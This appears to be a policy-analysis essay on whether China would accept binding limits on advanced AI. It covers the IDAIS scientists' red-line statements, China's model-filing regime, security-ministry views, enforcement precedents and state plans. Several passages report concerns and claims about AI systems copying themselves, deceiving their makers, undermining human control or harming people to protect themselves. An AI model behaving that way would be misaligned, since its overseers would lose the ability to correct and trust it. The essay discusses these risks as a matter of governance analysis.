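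The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the statement in English and Chinese. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, then BAAI's chairman, signed for the Chinese side. They wanted governments to register every model above a set capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Any system that crossed a "red line" would have to be shut down at once, along with all its copies.

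The Chinese version is, if anything, stronger than the English. In English, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk" within decades, while the Chinese version says that it will. The English version says developers should satisfy regulators that their systems will not cross the red lines, while the Chinese version makes this a condition of approval. This suggests that the signatories did not intend their warning only for foreigners. But nearly all the measures they proposed would be national laws, and the only international mechanism was a "coordination process".

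They went further in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently deceive its makers about these abilities. The signatories asked for multilateral agreements "with enforcement mechanisms". They also wanted an international audit of each country's rules, with access to world markets depending on the result.

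Thirteen of the 24 signatories on IDAIS's published list are at Chinese institutions. Besides the four who signed at Ditchley, they include Huang; Xue Lan, Tsinghua's leading expert on AI policy; Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu; and Li Hang, then ByteDance's head of research. Fu's signature is surprising because the Foreign Ministry firmly defends national sovereignty, and the statement requests foreign audits of domestic law.

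The Beijing red lines would not by themselves prevent superintelligence. The first bars an AI from improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", so a laboratory could still approve self-improvement.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the third meeting in Venice in September 2024, contains the strongest request in the series. It calls for states to set up, in the longer term, an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng and seven others from Chinese institutions signed. The organisers list Zhang Ya-Qin as a participant but not as a signatory. The statement also proposes international funds for research on verification, including mechanisms built into AI chips, so that states could check each other's claims. The Chinese signatories therefore wanted governments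 to fund work on the problem David Sacks raises when he complains that "we can't verify".

The signatories at the July 2025 Shanghai meeting wrote that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked for verifiable global red lines on what AI may do, an international body to coordinate standards, and proof of safety from developers. Zeng is not among the signatories, but Wei Kai and Hu Naying are. Both work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. CAICT tests models and helps write standards, so Wei and Hu are closer to regulation than most professors are.

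At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a narrower declaration on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They warned that people with little technical skill would have some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and asked states to commit to preventing this together. The declaration mentions loss of control only as one of the "broader set of challenges ahead". In under two years, the requests had moved from preventing dangerous models, to restricting how models behave, to stopping attacks by third parties. Two rival governments would find the last request easiest to accept, because neither would have to give up a model of its own.

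### The two calls of 2025 and Zeng Yi's interview

Two broader appeals were published between the Shanghai and London meetings. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, released in September 2025, said an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" was necessary and asked governments to reach one, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence followed in October.

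The Chinese press covered the October call through Zeng's interview with Peng Fei, a commentator at the *People's Daily*. China Daily published excerpts in English in February 2026, with a sympathetic editor's note that described the call as a temporary "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, supported by some AI pioneers. In the excerpts, Zeng neither endorses nor rejects a ban. He assumes that somebody may build superintelligence, and says that creating the first one might not require international cooperation but making it safe for everyone would. He expects the usual way of teaching models human values, in which people rate their answers, to fail on such a system, and hopes it might develop empathy and altruism by itself. He says countries with advanced AI have a special responsibility to prevent "reckless development" in "the absence of rules".

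Taken literally, that last phrase would allow superintelligence if it were regulated. Zeng sounded more pessimistic in April 2026, on a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders. MIRI quotes him as saying there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. If he is right, a ban would seem to follow, but he is not quoted as drawing that conclusion.

The table sets the strongest request in each text against the ladder of commitments.

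| Text | Strongest request | What it would mean for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training above GPT-4's level for six months | Temporary pacing, voluntary or by government order |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Nothing |
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Compulsory registration and forced shutdowns | National rules, with no international obligation |
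| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines, under agreements with enforcement | A binding limit on certain abilities |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international regime to prevent catastrophic models | A binding limit on development, at an unstated date |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Verifiable global red lines and an international body | A limit on how systems behave |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | An enforced international agreement by the end of 2026 | A binding limit, with its content left mostly to governments |
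| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition until science and the public are ready | Prohibition, with no mechanism specified |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled attacks | Better safeguards, but no ceiling |

### How close the signatories are to power

Yao has the most prestige. He heads Tsinghua's College of AI and its institute for theoretical computer science, whose undergraduate class has produced the founders of many Chinese start-ups. He states the danger more bluntly than most Western scientists. At Shanghai's 2024 World AI Conference, he said that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species and that, if they did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Xi sent him a public letter praising his scientific work in June 2024, three months after Yao signed the Beijing red lines. The letter does not show that Xi shares his fears, but it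 does show that signing did not put him out of favour with Xi.

Xue has more direct influence on policy. He advises the State Council from outside government, heads Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, and chaired the advisory committee that produced the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms for AI. Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance and directs a safety institute for the city of Beijing. He has also served on a UN advisory body and briefed the Security Council in 2023. Zhang Ya-Qin founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, and his standing comes more from business and science than from policy posts. None of the four belongs to the bodies that could commit China to a treaty.

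Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, may be the most important adviser, though he is not on the published lists of signatories for Ditchley, Beijing, Venice or Shanghai. He briefed the Politburo at its AI study session in April 2025. Three months later he told the World AI Conference that AI which managed its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, had not known him to speak publicly on the subject before. It is not publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing. If he did, its members heard a version of the intelligence-explosion argument some 19 months before *Qiushi* printed one.

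### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025 many of these people gained a shared institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It debuted at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, where Fu Ying presented it as China's equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes. (MIRI dates the founding to June 2025, which is when Singer and colleagues published their history of it.) Tsinghua is at its centre, and its other members include BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The last is an arm of the industry ministry that has little to do with AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent development.

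The British institute started with a budget of £50 million a year, employs more than 100 people and tests models itself. In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no budget, staff or research teams of its own, although some of its members evaluate models. Its website was only in English. Singer and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China abroad and advise the government, and that it does not impose safety requirements on Chinese companies.

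CnAISDA's name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The document it presented in Paris also differs between the two languages. The English text recommends setting "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could bring catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text recommends early warning about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. A threshold is a level at which somebody has to act, so the Chinese recommendation is weaker. The Ditchley statement, which independent scientists wrote, is stronger in Chinese than in English.

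Singer and colleagues proposed judging CnAISDA's influence by how seriously top leaders treated the most advanced AI systems at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and by whether concrete commitments followed. The results were mixed. CnAISDA ran the conference's first main session devoted to safety. There, Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, became the first official to confirm publicly that the government supported CnAISDA. The session also produced updated voluntary commitments for companies, but these did not define the frontier risks they were meant to address. Li Qiang's speech was much like the one he had given a year earlier, and Concordia AI could not identify any government body responsible for carrying out the Global AI Governance Action Plan.

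The association's government backing is better evidence that Beijing wants to take part in safety talks than that it would accept limits. It is weak evidence about limits because a government would want a representative in the talks whether it hoped to shape a treaty or prevent one. The United States has placed BAAI on its Entity List, an export blacklist, which could make taking part harder by discouraging American officials from working with the association.

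### What a collection of expert statements can show

People who cite Chinese scientists usually cite the alarmed ones. The main comparison of Chinese and American opinion, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), has the same bias by design. It includes only statements that acknowledge extreme risks or safety threats, because Wasil and Durgin did not set out to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. They searched for Chinese statements that contained the term for artificial general intelligence, then added related terms that turned up, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized government officials and senior academics who advise them, and Durgin, who reads Chinese, translated statements that had no English version.

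A comparison of Chinese and American texts found that experts in both countries worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote in a paper that catastrophe is the default result of an intelligence explosion. Fang Binxing, best known for designing China's internet censorship system, warned of AI that would harm people to protect itself. Chinese experts also worried about AI that generates content against "core Socialist values", a concern absent from the American texts.

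The sample is small, with 12 Chinese quotations from seven sources, and four of the quotations come from the Global AI Governance Initiative. More importantly, a search for worried experts cannot show how many experts are worried. The search would have found enough similar quotations to fill the paper whether 5% or 80% of China's leading AI scientists feared losing control. Wasil and Durgin acknowledge that their method is subjective and not comprehensive, and they call the Chinese scholars who raised existential risk an "influential minority". Estimating the size of that minority would require surveying a representative sample of Chinese researchers.

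The study also reflects conditions in June 2024, before China had announced a safety institute and before DeepSeek released the model that convinced Beijing it could compete at the frontier. Since then, people in higher positions have issued warnings, as the *Qiushi* article shows, and the incentive to race has grown.

### From scientists to leaders

The scientists' public statements may indicate what the leadership thinks, because Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting settled policy in public. Yao, Xue and Fu have signed requests for enforceable international red lines since March 2024, kept their positions and helped to build an organisation with official support. If the leadership had firmly decided against such limits, somebody would probably have told them to stop. The organisers of the Beijing dialogue report that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines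 when the scientists presented them. But the organisers have an interest in saying so, and officials can express enthusiasm to visitors without committing to anything.

Experts' ideas also appear to reach China's leaders. The 2021 norms from the committee that Xue chaired required AI to be "always under human control", and almost the same words recur in the 2023 initiative and in Xi's speech of July 2026. This is the clearest sign of Xi using an expert body's language, although the phrase is general enough to have had other sources. Elsewhere, it is less clear who influenced whom. In late February 2024, the standards committee TC260 told providers of generative AI to be cautious with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The scientists drew red lines around the same three abilities in Beijing less than two weeks later, so regulators and scientists were probably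 reading the same research.

Logogram argues that Chinese intellectuals have considerable leeway on subjects where the top leaders have not reached a clear opinion. If so, the declarations show that Beijing had not ruled out limits, which counts against Sacks's claim that China has rejected them. But they don't show that Beijing favours limits, and the leeway could disappear once it decides.

The scientists may have other motives too. Logogram thinks it plausible that some of them talk about safety to join a global class of farsighted technologists. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports Yao saying that Shanghai could attract overseas experts and become one of the world's main centres for AI safety governance, which is a reason to promote AI safety even without fearing AI. Tian Tian, who signed the Beijing and Shanghai statements,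 runs RealAI, a company that sells AI security products. But the warnings are unlikely to be a performance for foreigners, because many of the statements Logogram collected come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences and were not promoted abroad.

Other experts are less cautious. In an essay in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, Yang Jianlei dismisses panic about machines replacing people. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, urged the government in 2023 to give AGI the priority it once gave to nuclear weapons and its first satellite. The signatories also disagree about what to restrict. The Ditchley signatories wanted to register open-source copies of powerful models. When Fu launched CnAISDA, however, she argued against Bengio that open-source systems are safer because outsiders can find their faults, a position that also suits China's industry.

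The scientists' influence is better measured by which of their ideas officials have adopted than by access or shared phrases. The official texts now describe the danger as the scientists do, but contain none of the remedies the scientists proposed, such as forced shutdowns, international audits and a regime to prevent the most dangerous models. The scientists have had two to three years to persuade the government to adopt these remedies. That is a short time for a treaty, but a minister could have endorsed one of them in a speech by now.

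Scientists' signatures are weak evidence of their government's position in other countries too. Russell has signed the same five statements as Yao, and nobody takes that as evidence of what Washington would accept. Yao's signatures are somewhat more informative, because he works at a state university and the Party could silence him but has not.

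## How China controls AI at home

At Ditchley in 2023, Andrew Yao and his co-signatories asked governments to register every AI model above a set level of capability. China has a compulsory register of AI models, but inclusion depends on whether they are offered to the public, not how capable they are. A company must register a modest public chatbot but not a far more capable model that it trains and keeps in-house.

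The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the register of generative AI services. It had registered 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in the previous two months (国家网信办, 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, "Notice on generative AI services that have completed filing"). Local offices had recorded another 955 applications that run on a model already on the register.

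### One chatbot's route to approval

In April 2026, China's industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures requiring ethics reviews of AI projects. A company that wants to launch a chatbot built on its own model, for example, needs an ethics committee to review the project before work goes ahead. It may hire an outside centre for the review, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An earlier draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the ministries deleted that phrase, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

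The company then collects text to train the model on. In February 2024, the standards committee TC260 published guidelines explaining what the regulator expects, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. Under the guidelines, the company must discard any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Staff then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and 98% must be acceptable.

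After training, the company tests the chatbot's answers for the 31 risks listed in the guidelines. The first eight, which include inciting people to subvert state power, fall under "core socialist values", and later ones include discrimination and violations of privacy. The company asks the chatbot at least 1,000 test questions, and it has to answer 90% of them acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list. But it may refuse no more than 5% of the questions on another list, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history, so the company can't pass by making the chatbot avoid politics altogether.

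The company sends its results to the CAC's provincial office, along with a list of at least 10,000 keywords that it uses to screen content. Officials test the chatbot with their own questions, and the national office makes the final decision. Because a chatbot can influence public opinion, the company also enters its algorithm in a separate register, which the CAC opened in 2022, and states what the algorithm is for. Formally, the company is only putting its product on record (*bei'an* in Chinese), but it cannot launch the product until the CAC accepts the filing, so the procedure works like a licence.

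Once the chatbot is available, the app has to display the model's name and filing number. Since September 2025 the company has also had to label the chatbot's output with a visible notice and a hidden marker in the file's metadata. A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model avoids most of this and registers with the local office.

Another set of rules covers companion chatbots, meaning services that offer "continuous emotional interaction". The CAC and four other agencies issued the rules in April 2026, and they have been in force since 15 July. Companies must provide separate modes for different age groups, obtain parental consent for users under 14, and keep virtual partners and virtual relatives away from minors. If a user talks about suicide, the company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft rules would have required a human to take over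 the conversation, which is harder to do for millions of users.

### Where the rules stop

This procedure doesn't measure how capable the model is. No Chinese rule caps the computing power used in training or sets a level of ability at which a developer has to stop. The European Union doesn't cap computing power either, but it requires a developer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train a model to assess and reduce the systemic risks, and China has no equivalent requirement.

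The 2023 regulation behind the filing system also exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Hangzhou company could train a model a hundred times larger, use it to design its successor, and never file anything with the CAC. The "intelligence explosion" that *Qiushi* warned about, if it ever happened, would probably start in this kind of exempt work, inside a laboratory and before any release.

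The ethics review comes early enough to matter, but the reviewers sit on the company's own committee or work for a centre it has hired. China's general rules on research ethics, issued in 2023, require expert review only for a short list of AI projects: systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect those people, algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making where safety or health is at stake. The last category might cover some advanced AI agents, though a model's size and general ability are not criteria.

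Higher-ranking legislation adds little to China's AI regulations. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first national statute with a provision on AI. It promises state support for algorithm research, training data and computing infrastructure, and provides for ethics rules and risk assessment. Regulators could build on it, but it sets no limits on AI. A general AI law could set them, and three groups of legal scholars have drafted such laws. The latest draft, from Nanjing University, would prohibit certain uses of AI, such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, but no type of AI system. According to AI Safety in China, two articles in state media argued in April 2026 that it was too early for a general law.

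In *Chinese Assessments of AI* (2024), written with Rebecca Arcesati, the European analyst of Chinese technology policy Rogier Creemers wrote that Beijing put managing risk first, particularly where "regime integrity" was at stake. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the Shanghai conference in July, found regulators still focused on information security and content, and much less on catastrophic misuse or AI that escapes human control. The leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance duty.

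Chinese regulators have paid some attention to loss of control. Wang Lihong, a CAC official, listed five kinds of AI security risk at a press conference on 1 September, as Jiemian (界面, 2026) reported in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* ("AI currently faces five main security risks"). That month, a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* said the regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks. Earlier in the year, before the Shanghai conference, TC260 had set up a working group on AI safety and published a 90-page report on AI agents, which discusses limits on their autonomy and ways for people to intervene. *AI Safety in China* reports that a state-backed testing institution had also added the risks of the most advanced models to its benchmark. A government would need tests like these to enforce a limit on dangerous abilities, but it would also want them if its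 only aim were reliable products.

### The view from the Ministry of State Security

Chen Yixin's essay of September 2026 explains why the security services want control over AI. The Chinese text puts threats to political security first, then lists five other kinds of risk: cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, technology controls imposed by countries that lead in AI, strains on the governance of society, and changes in warfare. Chen worries that opaque algorithms and automated decisions could be biased and make it unclear who is responsible for mistakes. The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security* points out that he did not mention slowing down. The essay appeared a day after Amodei's, but Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no sign that the timing was coordinated.

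In Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, Kyle Chan gives an example of what the Party fears. Somebody could fake a video of Xi making an announcement, and it could spread quickly enough to cause chaos. The content rules and labels address this kind of danger.

Chen proposed going further than the present rules. He asked for a platform to supervise AI security and give early warning, stronger security reviews, and faster work on laws covering AI research and development as well as its application, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). A law on research and development could reach the models that the filing system misses, so this might be the essay's most encouraging proposal for people who hope for Chinese limits. But Chen also wanted more research on chips and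 software. He described innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement", in the translation that Cowhig (2026) published as *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*.

The ministry also runs China's counter-espionage work, so it would surely have a say in whether foreign inspectors could enter Chinese data centres. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the New York Times that Beijing was making clear it would never trade data sovereignty and political security for international safety agreements. That goes further than Chen's essay, which called for "a fair and open international AI rules system" and didn't discuss the terms of any agreement. Still, Chen listed foreign collection of Chinese data among his main worries, so he is unlikely to welcome inspectors who want to see how Chinese companies train their models.

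### Would a party that prizes control accept a limit?

Since the CAC's first draft rules for chatbots in 2023, some people on AI forums have argued that China's strictness at home is a reason to hope Beijing would accept limits on AI. They reason that if the Party fears a system nobody can direct, it has as much to fear from an American one as from a Chinese one, so it would gain from American limits too. If Washington offered to block large new training runs on condition that Beijing did the same, Beijing might agree for the sake of political stability alone.

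This argument is attractive because it requires little agreement about the danger. It applies even to the leaders Chan describes, who worry more about a mass movement than an existential threat.

China's domestic rules are weak evidence that its leadership would accept binding limits on superintelligent AI, because they control what models say rather than how capable they become. A model can pass every test in the TC260 guidelines while its developers make it more capable each year. Handling more than 1,200 filings may even have led officials to believe that AI is easy to control. Draft rules in 2023 seemed likely to slow the training of large models, but the CAC's final rules exempted models that the public cannot use. In 2026 the CAC also softened the companion rules, removing requirements that companies would have found hard to meet at scale. When content control and industrial growth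 conflict, the regulator seems to look for rules that companies can accept.

The Party may also want stronger AI as an instrument of control. Cowhig notes that the State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy includes using it in public safety, law enforcement and internet governance. Zhao Minglan (赵明兰), a commentator who writes a Chinese-language newsletter, argues that Beijing is bound to bet on any technology that changes the economy, military power and social control at once. Chen likewise writes that whoever has the better algorithms will hold the initiative on the battlefield.

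So the hopeful argument depends on whether China's leaders believe that a sufficiently capable system would stop obeying them. If they expect it to stay obedient, their desire for control is a reason to build it. The domestic rules provide almost no evidence of which outcome they expect. Xi's remark about forestalling loss of control and the *Qiushi* article are better evidence, although neither proposes a limit.

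Even a leadership that held this belief might resist inspections. Chinese regulators require companies to hand over their question lists and submit their products to official testing, but this is not a precedent for giving foreigners the same access. The more weight we give to the Party's desire for control, the more we should expect it to want a cap on training and to oppose letting anyone check its compliance. This helps to answer the claim that China would never sign, but it makes worries about cheating harder to address.

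### Could Beijing make its own developers comply?

A government could also sign an agreement in good faith and fail to restrain its own companies and provinces. That risk applies to *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI. It proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI systems, enforced partly by national regulators that are independent of politics. The regulators would license developers, largely according to the computing power used in training, and could stop training runs or dissolve companies.

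A critique of the plan, written for a policy exercise in which participants looked for weak points, argues that it misjudges how one-party states work. Chinese regulators are not independent and are not going to be. They answer to the Party, while central ministries, local governments and companies press them for exceptions. The critic imagines exceptions, such as under-reported training runs and manipulated tests, accumulating until a laboratory is close to superintelligence and its regulator either does not know or has gone along with it.

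The critic's main example of dependence is Ant Group. In November 2020, regulators halted the payments company's stock market listing shortly before trading was due to begin, after its founder Jack Ma had publicly criticised financial regulation. The regulators were certainly not acting independently, but the episode also shows that China's leaders can stop a very large company within days when they want to. A treaty would depend more on that power than on an independent regulator, as long as the leaders wanted to use it.

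Local governments are a more serious difficulty. Under the 2013–2017 air pollution plan, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. They changed their behaviour only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. Local officials earn promotion through growth and investment, and they already treat AI companies as regional champions. The critic's examples are the speech-recognition company iFlytek in Anhui and the cloud computing centres in Guizhou.

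Companies might also evade the rules without official help. The critic cites Pinduoduo, an online retailer whose apps exploited weaknesses in Android to collect users' data, and describes a scenario in which a laboratory trains several models, each below the legal threshold, and merges them into a far more capable one. Merging models probably would not add that much ability, but a developer could evade a threshold in other ways, such as under-reporting the computing power it used.

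It is also unclear which agency would enforce a cap. Authority over AI in China is split among several bodies, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Those that know most about testing models often have little power, while those with power lack the specialised staff to evaluate frontier models, the most capable at any given time. The same report describes a similar problem in the United States. Such a system could enforce a cap on computing power more easily than a cap on abilities, because counting chips and electricity takes less expertise than judging what a model could do.

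The critic leaves open the possibility of a treaty with China. Nuclear power offers a model, since Chinese regulators inside Party-led ministries work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Party's committees inside companies and research institutes could also report violations if the leadership told them to. The critic suggests that the United States may currently be the larger obstacle to a treaty.

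China's record of closing down industries is a better test than its ordinary regulation. In May 2021 the State Council promised a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, in which computers earn new coins by solving puzzles. By late June, provinces including Xinjiang and Sichuan had ordered mines to close. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining power fell from about 44% in May to zero in July and August, then returned to about 22% in September. The zero was probably wrong, because the estimates rely on miners' internet addresses and many Chinese miners had disguised theirs. One industry tracker still put the share at about 14% in October 2025.

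Private tutoring followed a similar course. In July 2021 Beijing banned companies from teaching school subjects for profit to children of compulsory school age. By late 2022 the education ministry counted fewer than 5,000 tutoring centres, down from 124,000. Many tutors kept teaching privately and charged more.

In both cases Beijing destroyed the visible industry within months to about a year, but part of it survived underground. How much that matters for AI depends on how large any one surviving project could be. Bitcoin miners can scatter their machines among small sheds and still earn money. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips that work closely together and draw enough electricity for a grid company to notice, so small hidden operators would be much less dangerous than their combined size suggests. However, provinces have much more reason to protect a successful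 AI company than they had to protect miners, who used a lot of power and employed few people.

A cap would also have to last, but Concordia AI found in 2025 that China enforces its AI rules in campaigns, with uneven enforcement between them. A ban on superintelligence could fail after a single year of lax enforcement, which is less time than a ban on mining can withstand.

On this evidence, Beijing could probably stop its large private companies from openly breaking a limit that Xi had personally endorsed. These cases are no reason to expect that a secret state project would comply, since nobody inside China would be trying to stop it.

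### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that educated Chinese people support regulating AI much more than pausing its development. In April 2024, researchers polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, the country's two most prestigious universities. China Brief's *Survey* (2024) reports that 85% agreed that the government should regulate AI and 6% disagreed. On whether to pause the development of large-scale AI worldwide for at least six months, 35% were in favour and 43% against. In an American poll on a similar question, about 60% supported a pause.

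About 80% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm, and 17% worried that it could eventually threaten the human race. They ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction. Even so, 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

The Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing organisation that Zeng Yi runs, found a similar split in an earlier survey. About 27% of its respondents supported a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and about 6% supported a pause on all large models. But 91% wanted every large model used in social services to follow a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance.

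Students at two elite universities do not represent China. They gave the researchers their WeChat IDs to be paid, which may have made some of them careful. Agreeing that the government should regulate AI is also a safe answer. The poll predates DeepSeek's success and the attack on Hugging Face, either of which could have changed people's minds.

Public opinion does little to constrain China's leaders, and better surveys would not change that. The leaders do not face competitive elections, and their censors influence which worries people can discuss. They do respond to protests, and in late 2022 they abandoned strict Covid controls soon after demonstrations in several cities. If people ever protested over AI, the cause would more likely be lost jobs than superintelligence. For now, public opinion gives the leaders no strong reason to agree to binding limits on superintelligent AI, and it would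 probably not stop them from doing so.

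## What state plans and company goals aim at

China's leaders could sign a ban on superintelligence and carry on much as before if they mainly want AI in factories, hospitals and phones, but if they are racing to build superintelligence, they would have to give up something they consider decisive. The state's published plans fit the first aim better. However, several of China's leading AI companies, which train the models, openly aim at AGI or beyond.

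### Adoption targets

The government's main programme for AI is "AI Plus", a set of instructions to ministries and provinces that the State Council (2025) released on 26 August. It covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. AI-powered smartphones are among the devices it wants to promote and would presumably count, so China could probably reach both figures without much better models. A follow-up policy on manufacturing similarly aims for three to five general-purpose models in deep use across the sector, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

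Parts of AI Plus would also help a country that was racing to build AGI. The State Council wants breakthroughs in AI chips, "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and new model architectures. But Matt Sheehan, quoted in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (afraw, 2025), points out that the document does not give AGI as the reason for any of these goals and contains relatively little about frontier models.

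The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, has more authority and sets priorities up to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of responses by China specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, against six in the previous one. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) shows that many of the formulations come almost word for word from AI Plus. The previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, so the emphasis has moved towards deployment.

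The planners also want to manage risks throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, much as Xi proposed to the Politburo in 2025. The only specific dangers they name are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

### Phrases that sound like a race

China's 15th Five-Year Plan aims to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". It also calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", an instruction that a War on the Rocks article (2026) on hotlines and similar measures quotes to show how central AI is to the plan. Together, the two phrases make it sound as though China is racing for supremacy in AI, but the second seems to apply to science and technology as a whole. In EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an English translation for a project on Chinese legal reform, what seems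 to be the same instruction refers to "a dominant position of technological development" and opens a part that also covers nuclear fusion, gene editing and polar exploration.

MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) describes the other phrase, "extraordinary measures", as support for China's bid to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. EUCLERA translates it as "unconventional measures". In the plan, the phrase applies to weak links in China's supply chains. The examples include chips, machine tools, high-end instruments and basic software, but not AI, although AI depends on two of them.

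The planners write of gaining the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition", and Chorzempa notes their military metaphors. He also finds striking similarities to the US AI Action Plan, which aims at "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A country can compete hard over AI without trying to build superintelligence, and the published plan is evidence only that China is competing.

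### Half a sentence on AGI

The plan contains one possible reference to AGI. Alongside research topics such as AI agents and swarm intelligence, it encourages "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in EUCLERA's wording. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) takes the phrase as the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document. Johanna Costigan, a writer who contributed to the DigiChina forum, thinks the term refers to AI with many uses, whereas American definitions usually emphasise humanlike intelligence.

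The same dispute arose on the forum LessWrong, under the post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*. One commenter objected that Chinese AI plans had used the phrase since 2017. The reply was that a five-year plan usually affects how provincial leaders earn promotion, so the phrase would now attract new state resources.

The commitment is weak under either translation. "Exploring pathways" sets no deadline and specifies no method, and the premier's 2026 work report, which sets the government's tasks for the year, does not mention AGI. The commitment also falls far short of the priority that Zhu Songchun wanted for AGI.

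The plan's list of brain science projects contains a firmer promise, to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". Brain-inspired research tries to copy how the brain works, which is a different approach from the large language models that Chinese companies sell. Some scientists therefore have state backing to work on general intelligence of some kind. The planners do not say how capable the system should be, so it is hard to tell whether they mean something ambitious or a conventional research project described in ambitious terms.

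### How much money is attached

Neither AI Plus nor the five-year plan's chapters on AI set a budget for AI. The State Council promises more fiscal and financial support without naming a sum. The largest figure in circulation, 10 trillion yuan (about $1.4 trillion), is a projection of what AI-related industries will produce in 2030, cited by the head of the state planning agency in March 2026. The national AI investment fund started in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion).

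Much of China's support for AI is indirect. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management reports that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price preference for domestic products in government purchasing. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute says some large banks aim to increase their lending to innovative companies by about 30%. These measures help technology companies in general, and some of the money never reaches AI research. In 2025, afraw visited Shanghai's "AI Town", which a professor who worked there described as "just real estate", and found a huge campus with many empty buildings.

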